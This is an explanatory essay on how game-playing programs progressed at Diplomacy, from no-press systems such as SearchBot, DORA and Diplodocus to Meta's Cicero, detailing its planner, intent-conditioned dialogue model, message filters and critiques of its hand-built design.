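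Trust between players may depend on free conversation, partly because joint attacks need exact coordination. If Italy agrees to support Austria into Bohemia but misunderstands which army is moving, the attack fails just as it would if Italy had lied, and Austria may not be able to tell the difference. People also talk a lot when they can. The data that Bakhtin and colleagues obtained from webDiplomacy included 40,408 games with conversation and about 12.9 million messages, or roughly 319 per game. A program that sent only a few stock proposals would be competing for allies with people who could explain themselves, reassure each other and pass on gossip.

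However, a player can also earn trust through actions, as people do in the silent game. A program could have turned a formal proposal into a fixed English sentence, such as "Will you support my army from Vienna to Bohemia?", and then kept its side of the deal. That might have been enough to hold an equal share against casual players, but it seems unlikely to have worked against experts who were all talking to each other. The premise is therefore stronger for expert play than for average play, and much of the discussion of Diplomacy's difficulty did not distinguish between the two.

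The step from free conversation to near-human understanding looks like the weakest of the four, even on the evidence of the time, but it did have support. Players hint and bluff, and a message may depend on a promise made several turns earlier. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that earlier work on strategic dialogue had kept to easier settings, with a single human partner, shorter conversations and simpler strategies. Programs that developed their communication through self-play had completed their tasks in language that people could not interpret. A language model also tends to copy the style of its own previous messages, so one incoherent message makes the next more likely. Over a game with hundreds of messages, small errors could add up until nobody wanted to deal with the player. Meta put the premise most strongly in its announcement, writing that an agent that doesn't talk like a real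 person, with empathy and knowledge of the game, won't find partners.

But a program might talk competently about the game without understanding much else, because most of the talk in Diplomacy covers a narrow range of subjects. Loeb's formal language had already covered nearly all the concepts involved. Designers since the 1980s had also kept the choice of moves separate from the messages, so the part of a program that handled language would not have to do all the strategic thinking. The researchers in the 2016 survey seem to have distinguished between narrow and open-ended conversation too, since they expected a machine to handle phone banking more than a year before it could answer open-ended questions on any subject.

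In 2016, such understanding seemed eight to ten years away, going by the survey's medians for the conversational milestones. In 2021, language models still made mistakes in arithmetic as simple as 4 plus 5 and easily lost track of the conversation, which gave little confidence that they could be useful allies in Diplomacy.

By then, though, there was also considerable evidence for a shorter wait. Game programs had improved faster than expected. Programs were beating StarCraft II grandmasters in 2019, when the survey's median date for beating the very best players was still three years away. GPT-2 appeared that same year, and GPT-3, a much larger successor, followed in 2020. Researchers had moved several of their own forecasts earlier. Given these developments, a wait of several years was easier to defend in August 2021 than one of several decades, and Kokotajlo's date of 2025 is consistent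 with that.

Forecasters could not have known from any of this whether somebody would obtain the necessary data. Brown told No Priors that the team searched the internet for sites with records of games in which players conversed. One popular site had periodically deleted its records, and others refused to share theirs. Only webDiplomacy had a meaningful amount to offer, and Brown said the project would never have happened without its agreement.

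## Programs that played without talking, 2019 to 2022

Records from webDiplomacy had already helped researchers working on no-press Diplomacy, the version played without talking. In early 2019 the best no-press program was still Albert, whose author had written its rules by hand. By October 2022 a program had finished first in a tournament with 62 people. Most of that progress came from training programs on human games and having them search for better moves than people usually make. A third method, self-play, had worked very well in chess and Go but turned out to be risky in a game with partners.

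### Copying human moves

DipNet, the 2019 program, is a neural network, a program with many internal values that are adjusted during training. It predicts what a person would order next from the current board and the previous turn's orders. It chooses orders one unit at a time, taking neighboring units one after another, so that each order can fit the ones before it. Paquette and colleagues found that it predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the player's preceding orders for the same turn, and a power's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. A unit has 26 possible orders on average, so random guessing would be right far less often.

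Imitation was enough to beat the hand-written programs. One DipNet playing six copies of Albert won 28.9% of its games outright, while one Albert playing six copies of DipNet won 5.8%.

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further through self-play. Its overall rating hardly changed, but it became worse at cooperating. To measure this, they counted a program's support for another power's unit as effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. The share of effective supports was 10.2% for the version that only imitated people and 5.3% after self-play, even though the program offered such support more often after self-play.

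### Searching one turn ahead

Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, found a way to make reinforcement learning work better. Their program could not examine every possible move, so it used samples:

1. It drew a number of plausible sets of orders for its own power.
2. It drew several guesses about what the other six players would order.
3. It tried each of its own sets against each guess, and used a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions were.
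4. It chose the set with the best average, and the main network then learned to make similar choices.

Repeating this can send a program in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Two of the three versions they tested therefore trained against a mixture of earlier opponents instead of only the latest one. The strongest version scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, while a single DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of that version. Even so, Anthony and colleagues wrote in June 2020 that programs were far weaker than people at no-press Diplomacy.

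That was out of date by October, when Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) described SearchBot, a program from Facebook's AI laboratory, in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. They first trained a network to imitate the moves of players with above-average ratings in 46,148 games from webDiplomacy. Before each turn, SearchBot listed the most likely sets of orders for all seven powers and looked for an approximate equilibrium among them. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

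The program found an equilibrium by a method called regret matching. It simulated the same turn repeatedly. After each round, it worked out how much better each alternative move would have done for each player, and made the better moves more likely in the next round. To judge a position, it let the imitation network play two or three more turns and then estimated the final score. Computing a move usually took 2 to 20 minutes.

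SearchBot looked only one round ahead, as Loeb's program had in the early 1990s, but its search was much more useful because it relied on realistic predictions of what people would do on that turn and afterwards. Against six copies of DipNet, the imitation network scored 20.2% by itself and 51.1% with the search.

SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, winning 16, drawing 43 and losing 57. Its average score of 26.6% was nearly twice the equal share, and it ranked 17th among 901 no-press players. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the program during the three months of play, so the score combines results from slightly different versions.

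To test whether a good player could find a weakness and keep using it, which website ratings don't show, Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 world championship, to play individually against six copies of each program. Over 35 games per program, they averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the new imitation network and 5.7% against SearchBot, where they scored only when playing as France. This is impressive, but six copies of one program may also coordinate unusually well because each predicts the others' moves in the same way, which would put a lone human at a disadvantage that has little to do with skill.

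SearchBot had a clear weakness late in the game. When another power was about to win, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed to stop the leader. The champion Andrew Goff reviewed seven of its games and scored one of these games 2 out of 10. He scored another 10 out of 10 and called it the only one that suggested AI could eventually beat people consistently.

### Why self-play works for two players

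SearchBot relied on human games, but the strongest chess and Go programs had learned without any. There is a good mathematical reason why this works in two-player games.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one player wins what the other loses has a value *v*. One player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that wins at least *v* on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that limits those average winnings to *v*. If the game favors neither player, *v* is a tie, so a player using such a strategy can't lose on average.

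Self-play can find such a strategy. Suppose two learners play many rounds and average a result of *w* for A. Suppose also that both have learned well, so that neither could have improved its average by more than a small amount ε by sticking to any one strategy throughout. Write *ā* and *b̄* for the average strategies they used, and *U* for A's winnings. Then:

$$\max_a U(a,\bar b) \le w + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_b U(\bar a,b) \ge w - \varepsilon$$

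The left side means that A had little regret, and the right side means the same for B, since B gains exactly what A loses. A can always get at least *v* against a fixed strategy, so *w* is at least *v* − ε. A's average strategy therefore wins at least *v* − 2ε against any opponent, including one it has never played. With more training, ε shrinks toward zero.

The argument fails in seven-player Diplomacy. The scores still add up to 100%, but Austria and Italy can both gain at Germany's expense, so a good result for Italy no longer means a bad one for Austria. The other six players' lack of regret therefore puts no useful limit on how badly Austria might do against different opponents.

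Partners also need to agree on things that have no single right answer. Suppose Austria and Italy can take a province from Germany if one attacks and the other supports. It may not matter much which one attacks, but they have to agree on which. Two copies of a program trained together might settle on Austria attacking and coordinate perfectly with each other. But if the program then plays Austria beside a human Italy who is used to attacking in that position, both attack, their armies bounce, and Germany keeps the province. More self-play would not help, because the program still wouldn't learn what people do.

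Language is the extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

### Superhuman with two players, average with seven

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested self-play on both kinds of game in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their program, DORA, learned without any human data. It used an equilibrium search like SearchBot's and discovered new moves by taking a promising set of orders and changing those of a few neighboring units.

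DORA first learned to play France vs. Austria, a popular two-player version that uses the full map and still requires 18 centers to win. Five strong players, including the top-ranked one on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it and could practice as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73% as France, which is the harder side. After a correction for luck in its own random choices, its average was 78%, and none of the five had a winning record against it.

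DORA was still far from the unbeatable strategy in the theorem. In a game this large, a program can play better than any person and still be far from unbeatable. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 86% of the time, even against DORA's best version.

With seven players, DORA did much worse. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this version only against other programs:

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
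|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA from the first | 3.2% |

DORA scored below the equal share among programs that had learned from people, and those programs did terribly among copies of DORA. The last two rows show two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet each did poorly when playing with the other. They seem to have developed different ways of cooperating, much as the theory would predict.

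Starting from human play helped, but the benefit faded with further training. One version began with networks trained on human games and then practiced against itself. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000, as it drifted away from the way people play.

DORA eventually played against people in seven-player games, in the 2022 tournament described below. It averaged 13% over 50 games, roughly what an average player scores, although its method had beaten the best players one on one.

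### A planner that stays close to people

Imitation alone has the opposite problem, producing human-like moves that are too weak. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a compromise called piKL, which searches for good moves but penalizes departures from an anchor policy, a model of how people usually play.

Suppose the anchor policy gives move *a* the probability τ(*a*), and the program estimates the value of the move as *Q*(*a*). It chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to make this as large as possible:

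$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The left-hand sum is the program's expected score. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which measures how far the program's choices are from human ones. It is zero if they match and grows quickly if the program often makes moves that people almost never make. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

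At the best mixture, the program can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. That means *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) must be the same for every move. Rearranging gives a simple rule:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The program takes the human probability of each move, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's value, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. (The full algorithm has an extra term that shrinks as the search continues.)

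In an invented example, Italy has promised to support Austria into Bohemia but could attack Trieste instead. People in positions like this keep their word 90% of the time. The program estimates that Italy will finish with 20% of the points if it keeps its promise and 50% if it attacks Austria.

With λ = 0.1, keeping faith has a weight of 0.9 × e², or about 6.65, and stabbing has a weight of 0.1 × e⁵, or about 14.84, so the program stabs 69% of the time. With λ = 1, the weights are about 1.10 and 0.16, and it stabs 13% of the time, only slightly more often than a person would. The two choices are equally likely when λ is about 0.14.

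The rule has no term for honesty, so Italy's promise matters only if it changes the human probabilities or the estimated values, for example because stabbing Austria would bring retaliation later. If the program underestimates the retaliation, it will stab too often.

Jacob and colleagues found that a program could play better without playing less like a human. In chess, a network trained on players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a search that stayed close to the network's choices raised this to 54.3%. Good players plan ahead, so a model that also plans can predict them better. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network.

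A much weaker penalty produced a stronger player. In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for an ordinary equilibrium search using the same networks. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be luck. A better argument for piKL is that it predicted people more accurately without playing worse.

### Diplodocus

Diplodocus, the program that did best against people, combined piKL with self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes two changes from the earlier work. The researchers kept the same human anchor policy throughout training, so self-play could improve the program without pulling it toward habits that people don't share. They also stopped using one value of λ for every player. When planning a turn, Diplodocus drew each player's λ at random from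 between 0.0001 and 0.1, which allowed for some players who follow human habits closely and others who mostly look for the best move.

For its own moves, Diplodocus used 0.0001 after the opening turn. By the simplified rule above, a gain of about 0.02 percentage points in expected score would then cancel a nine-to-one human preference for another move. The anchor policy therefore did very little to restrain Diplodocus directly. It mainly affected how the program predicted other players' moves and valued positions.

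The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the λ values used in their training. In a pool of programs, they scored 29% and 28%, compared with 13% for DORA and 7% for SearchBot. Both versions then entered a tournament with DORA and BRBot, a program trained to play as well as possible against the human imitation network.

The organizers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. They ran 200 games, each with six people and one of four programs, so each program played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. Players had five minutes per turn. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid people by the hour instead of by results. To keep games to a few hours, they gave each one a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year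 from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913 on. The contractor running the tournament ended some of the first 80 or so games too early before the researchers corrected the mistake.

These are the top six of the 43 participants with at least five games, along with DORA. The Elo rating adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the powers a player drew.

| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
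|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ± figures are standard errors. Diplodocus-High finished about three standard errors above the equal share, so it was almost certainly better than the average participant. Its lead over the best people is much less certain. The person in fifth place, who played more games than any program, averaged five points less than Diplodocus-High, only about one standard error of the difference. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other only one. The researchers claimed only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group.

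The tournament is also weak evidence that Diplodocus was better than BRBot. The games between programs are stronger evidence, because BRBot scored only 18% in them.

Three experts then reviewed 28 games each, seven by each program, without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, and another called it very weak. The expert who praised it also said it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning cooperation it had worked to set up. The same expert said of Diplodocus-High that many great no-press players care little about cooperation, but that this "will not hold up in press games".

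### The view from mid-2022

By the summer of 2022, someone forecasting full press could conclude fairly confidently from the papers on SearchBot, DORA and piKL that programs could already choose moves well enough to beat most online players when nobody could talk. The Diplodocus results did not come out until that October.

The forecaster also had reason to expect quick progress. Anthony and colleagues had described programs as far weaker than people, and SearchBot's results came out only four months later.

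It was reasonable to guess that the new methods would help with negotiation too, though nobody had published a test of this with actual deals. The entrants in the 2018 competition had struggled to judge deals, partly because the success of a joint attack depends on what everyone else does. A planner like piKL could forecast the other players' moves far more realistically, which should make it easier to tell a good offer from a bad one.

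It was harder to say how much of the skill would carry over to games with conversation. The best numbers came from Paquette and colleagues, who compared different kinds of human games. Players gave about 14% of their supports to other powers whether or not they could talk privately. Of those supports, 7.7% were effective in games without private talk and 23.6% in games with it. So players who could talk cooperated about three times as effectively, although different people may have chosen the two kinds of game. Even with private talk, only about 3.4% of all supports were effective help for another power. Players mostly support their own units, and a program's skill at that would still be useful.

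Goff's comments on SearchBot suggested that its skill in silent games might not carry over to games with conversation. In one game SearchBot, playing Austria, built an early fleet and then concentrated on Russia instead of Turkey. Goff thought this was passable in a silent game but close to suicidal with conversation, because Russia and Turkey could agree to punish it. In another game, SearchBot's neighbors destroyed it within a few years. Goff considered that mostly bad luck in a silent game, but something players have a lot of control over when they can talk. Goff wrote that SearchBot's tactics were good enough once it had a decent start, but questioned whether it would get one in games with conversation.

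The silent games did not show how well a program would do with conversation. A score of 26.6% might become 20%, or 5%, depending on how well the program talked. DORA's trouble with partners also suggested that a program could not learn to talk to people through self-play, however much computing power it had, and would need records of human conversation. DipNet's designers had assembled a large collection of games that other researchers could apply to use, but it did not include the players' messages.

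Given all this, a forecaster should no longer have expected a long wait because of tactics, and should have been uncertain mainly about language and trust. A forecast of success within a few years was easy to defend by then, but nothing in the published work pointed to that same autumn. The rule behind piKL also works in games with conversation if the human probabilities take account of what the players have just told each other, and Cicero used it this way.

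## How Cicero turned plans into messages

Cicero kept the kind of planner that had worked in games without messages and used language models to connect it to human conversation. One model predicted players' orders from the board and their messages. The planner chose Cicero's moves, and another model wrote messages about them.

### One turn, step by step

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a loop that runs many times in each negotiation period:

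1. A model trained on human games takes the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and predicts what each player is likely to order. These predictions are the anchor policy.
2. The planner adjusts the predictions to allow for what each player stands to gain, and picks the best orders for Cicero.
3. Before writing to a player, Cicero also picks orders that it would like that player to give. The planned orders for both sides make up the intent.
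4. The dialogue model writes candidate messages to go with the intent.
5. Filters reject messages that look like nonsense, contradict the plan or give too much away, and Cicero sends one that passes.
6. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again. At the end of the turn it plays the orders from its latest plan.

In the sample exchange about Bohemia and Bulgaria, Cicero plays Austria. Its intent is for Austria to move to Bohemia and for Italy to support that move, and the dialogue model turns this into a friendly request. When Italy asks for support in return, Cicero plans again and agrees in its next message. The dialogue model is in effect translating formal proposals, like those in Loeb's language, into English.

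Each message took 10 to 30 seconds to produce, which is slow when a turn lasts five minutes and six people may be writing at once. Brown and colleagues therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update Cicero's orders. A new message from Germany did not interrupt a reply to France already under way, because with such interruptions Cicero might never have finished a reply. The reply to France could therefore be slightly out of date.

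Cicero also had to decide whether to send a message. A separate model, trained on human games, predicted whether a player would send another message in the same situation. But players in the top 5% by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a program that imitated the average would have missed chances to cooperate. The team therefore added rules that made Cicero try to write to every other player on each turn of the first two years, and after that to any player its plan involved in a support, a convoy or a joint attack.

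### Labeling the messages

The team built the dialogue model by further training a general language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network) on webDiplomacy's records. These covered 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversation, and contained 12,901,662 messages. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale of 1 to 5. In play, the team always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

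To make the model follow a plan, the team also had to show it what plan the writer of each of those messages had in mind. The records contain only the messages and the players' final orders. Those orders can be misleading, because the writer may have been lying or may have changed plans later in the turn.

For example, England asks France whether it wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France says no, because that army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. In the final orders, England supports the move to Holland, but its first message was about helping the army stay in Belgium. A model trained on the final orders would learn to connect that message with the wrong plan.

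The team dealt with this by training a model to guess players' orders from their conversation, and using its guesses as labels:

1. They removed the turns most likely to involve lies. For each turn, they calculated how likely it was that somebody would begin the next one with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the labeling model on the remaining "truthful" subset.
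2. To label a message, they cut off the conversation right after it, so that later changes of plan could not affect the guess.
3. They then added an invented message from each side saying that it had entered those orders. This made the model treat the proposal as agreed, and its prediction became the label.

In the example, England's question now gets the label it should have, with the fleet supporting Belgium and the French army staying there.

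The researchers checked the method on 194 messages they had labeled by hand. A basic version included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%. The last step fixed only about eight messages, perhaps because the team had judged only one turn in twenty suspicious enough to remove.

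### How a reply changes the plan

Conversation affects Cicero's strategy through the anchor policy, which predicts how people would move. If people who have just written "I'll support you" usually do so, the policy gives support a higher probability. The planner then runs piKL, which weighs these predictions against each player's interests.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. Cicero has just offered to call off the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. They tried three replies:

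- **England agrees.** It offers to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero puts the chance that England will retreat to the North Sea at 85%. It withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- **England refuses.** It answers that Cicero has been fighting it all game and might stab it. Cicero now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, leaves its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.
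- **England asks for too much.** It will leave the Channel if Cicero moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. The planner finds that this would leave Cicero too exposed. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

A model that only imitated people might well have accepted the third offer. In one of the team's tests, Cicero played England, and the imitation model gave a 94% chance to a convoy to Norway, the natural move. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% chance to a convoy to Belgium, which was what Russia wanted. In human games, players usually write such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign that the move was coming. Meta AI's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), gives a similar example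 in which a player gets the program to abandon Paris by thanking it for agreeing to leave.

The planner makes this trick much harder. Cicero chooses its own orders *a* to maximize

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where *u* is its expected share of the points and τ is the probability under the anchor policy. Suppose Norway has all of the remaining 15%. The false thanks then give Belgium an advantage of 0.003 × log(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005. If the convoy to Norway is worth even 0.6 percentage points more in expected score, Cicero goes to Norway anyway.

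Cicero does not explicitly judge whether a message is a lie. Like Diplodocus, it draws λ at random when it predicts other players' moves, and Cicero draws from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. If England promises to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, Cicero predicts a higher chance of an attack, even if the message sounds sincere.

When predicting moves, Cicero had to account for which messages each player had seen, a problem that doesn't arise in silent games. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, it shouldn't predict that France will respond to it, because France hasn't seen the messages. Cicero therefore analyzed its relationship with each player separately, considering up to 35 sets of orders for each side and simulating the turn 256 times.

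This leaves out deals between other players. If Germany has promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, for example, Cicero should expect their orders to match even if it can't tell which. It therefore sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gave more weight to combinations whose orders tend to occur together.

Cicero used a network trained through self-play, without any conversation, to estimate how often orders go together. Simulating millions of negotiations would have taken far too much computation, but human game records show which moves people make together after talking, and the team kept the self-play close to those joint patterns. A program using the resulting estimates of how good each position was scored 55% against six programs that coordinated their moves, compared with 47% when it used estimates from a method like that of Diplodocus. Against programs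 that acted independently, it scored 22% with the new estimates and 26% with the old ones. The new estimates are based on the assumption that other players will work together, so they help only against players who coordinate.

### What the intents added

After choosing its own orders, Cicero chose which orders to request from the other player. It picked the ones that would help it most from those the player was reasonably likely to give and people might plausibly discuss at that point. An imitation model that required less compute predicted both sides' moves for the following turn.

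Changing the intent changes the message, even if the board and conversation stay the same. In one example, Cicero plays England. If it plans to take Belgium with French help, it asks France to support the move from Edinburgh. If it plans to go to Norway instead, it only asks France what the plan for Belgium is. If it plans to help France take Belgium, it offers support.

To measure the effect, two expert players on the team rated messages for 126 positions from human games. They did not know which version of the model had written each message. They judged whether it was consistent with the board, fitted the planned moves, and was notably better than an average person's.

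| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the board added | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With the board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Information about the board did the most to reduce the model's untrue statements. Adding intents improved that score by only four messages out of 126, which could easily be chance. Intents most clearly helped keep messages consistent with the plan, fixing 12 of the 21 remaining failures. The quality score rose by ten messages, which is encouraging but not conclusive with so few positions.

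The plain language model had no information about the plan, but its messages fitted the plan 76.2% of the time. Some plans are obvious from the conversation, and a vague message is unlikely to contradict the plan. So 92.9% is less impressive than it would be if an uninformed model scored near zero.

USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a repost of a news story from Science, quotes Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs at the University of Southern California. Gratch called the work impressive but said of the about 10% of messages that conflicted with the plan or the board, "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap." The criticism is fair as a description of the dialogue model, but the figure doesn't show how often people in real games received a bad message, because the experts rated messages before any filtering and chose positions they found interesting.

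### The filters

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game. One absurd message could lose it an ally or lead to further absurd messages, so the team used several kinds of filter to catch mistakes.

The largest filter was a set of 16 classifiers, programs trained to distinguish real human messages from damaged ones. The team produced damaged messages in bulk by swapping place names, so that "Move to Paris" became "Move to Picardy", or by having a weaker model fill in missing words without seeing the board. They made further sets to target faults they had noticed in the dialogue model, which often miscounted units by one or two, mishandled words like "can't" and gave poor reasons after "because". If any classifier rated a message likely enough to be damaged, Cicero discarded it.

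On a test set of 362 messages, including 96 that experts had labeled as nonsense, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. Nonsense made up 24% of the 1,448 messages used to tune them. The classifiers caught 90% of it but rejected 63% of all the messages, so about two-thirds of the rejected messages were sensible. This was acceptable because the dialogue model could write another message. Filtering would have reduced nonsense to about 6% of the remaining messages, though the real improvement was probably smaller because the team had chosen the settings on the same data. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of what the model wrote.

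A second filter checked messages against Cicero's plan. It compared how likely Cicero's planned orders looked before and after adding the message to the conversation, and rejected the message if they became clearly less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) and rejected 24% of the other messages. With only 20 contradictions in the test, the true catch rate could well be 20 points higher or lower.

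The third filter was meant to keep Cicero from revealing an attack to its victim. This was a risk because Cicero based its messages on its intents, the orders it meant to give, which also helped it coordinate with allies. For important messages, Cicero compared eight candidates and predicted how the recipient would respond to each. If the choice made enough difference to its expected score, it dropped the three worst and picked one of the other five at random. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

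Simple handwritten rules also filtered the messages. Cicero could not repeat a message word for word in the same turn, or open a conversation with a message shorter than 20 characters. A list of about 100 words and phrases blocked topics such as time zones, the internet and previous games. The model had learned to chat about these things as human players do, but it had no facts about them and made them up. The rules on style, content and rude language together removed 15.5% of a sample of 1,330 raw messages, most of them because they were too short.

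Some mistakes got through all of Cicero's message filters. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy whether it could move an army to Venice. Later in the same conversation, Cicero said it wasn't a fan of the move, and Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### What the dialogue model did not have to do

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, explained that the intents left the language model with little need to learn strategy, or even which moves were legal. The planner considered only legal orders and had already compared their likely results. The language model had to express a given plan in a way that suited the conversation, which is much easier than devising one.

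In another exchange from the session, ClayStep, who had been to a talk about Cicero, thought the language model itself had suggested good moves to a human player. The team, posting as MetaAI_Official, replied that the suggestions were good because the planner had found them first. A different language model did propose candidate orders for the planner, but many were bad, and the search had to filter out the bad ones.

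If another player suggested a move that was not on Cicero's list, the planner would also evaluate it and might play it. Loeb had described this kind of shared search, and Cicero did it with people writing ordinary English.

The model behind the anchor policy still had to interpret slang, abbreviations and half-finished agreements to predict what a player was likely to order. Messages affected the planner only through these predictions, so it would treat a long, angry message and a short, polite one the same way if they led to the same predicted orders.

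The team also left parts of human negotiation unsolved. An intent contained only moves, so the planner couldn't direct the dialogue model to ask a useful question, explain a decision or reveal a secret at the right moment. Cicero evaluated its messages only by their effect on the current turn, not by their effect on a relationship over the rest of the game. The dialogue model could still write reassuring or friendly messages by imitating people, but no part of the system planned them.

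Cicero is strong evidence that, at least in fast games, a program can negotiate like a person without understanding language almost as well as one. People who expected a long wait for such a program had assumed otherwise. Cicero's dialogue model was small even by 2022 standards and had trouble counting to eighteen, yet the complete system achieved human-level results in the league.

### A hand-built hybrid

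Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought this design was the main lesson of Cicero. In an essay written within days of the announcement and later republished by Communications of the ACM, they called the results impressive but argued that people should not credit them to bigger language models.

Marcus and Davis began their case with how much of Cicero people had designed by hand. Engineers decided in advance which modules it would have and how they would interact. They also collected or made unusually varied training data, including expert ratings of messages and the artificial sets for errors in counting and negation. Marcus and Davis considered parts of the system neurosymbolic, a combination of neural networks and explicit symbols such as the formal orders in an intent. They thought Cicero had more in common with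 classical AI than most recent systems did.

Marcus and Davis then asked what would happen if the game changed. People could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with a new rule for air forces. Marcus and Davis guessed that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch, and that its developers would first have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games. A self-play program for Go could move to a larger board with very little new human work. In its announcement, Meta AI also acknowledged that Cicero can only play Diplomacy, but suggested that the techniques could be useful elsewhere.

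If Marcus and Davis are right, Cicero is little evidence of general language ability. It shows that experts could build a good negotiator for one game around a modest language model. It does not show that a language model would negotiate well without the system built around it, or that Cicero could do other tasks they mention, such as planning a wedding. The team's choice of problem fits this reading, because Brown told No Priors that they had wanted one that "just scaling up" existing techniques would not solve.

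The opposing view is that data and computing power deserve more of the credit. Cicero's modules were mostly neural networks, and several were language models further trained on human games. Training the dialogue model took 256 graphics processors and nearly 13 million messages. The planner also needed heavy computation every turn. Brown told No Priors that adding search to a poker program had helped as much as making the model about 100,000 times larger, so it would be odd to treat search as an alternative to computing power. On this view, the handwritten parts compensated for the weaknesses of a small model, and a larger one would need fewer of them.

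One of the team's experiments is poor evidence that the intents were unnecessary, even though the version without them scored higher. In it, a single copy of Cicero played against six programs that imitated human moves and messages. The full system scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. The imitation programs had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they favored a player that wrote a lot, whatever it wrote, and removing the filters let Cicero send more messages. Against six copies of Cicero, which were less easily influenced this way, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal one-seventh share.

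A test with human players would have been better, but the team didn't run one. It explained on Reddit that a plain language model would probably have frustrated the players, who would soon have recognized it as an AI. That expectation is reasonable given the ratings on the 126 positions, but those ratings apply to one small model. None of the component tests used a larger dialogue model, so they don't show whether the intents would help such a model less.

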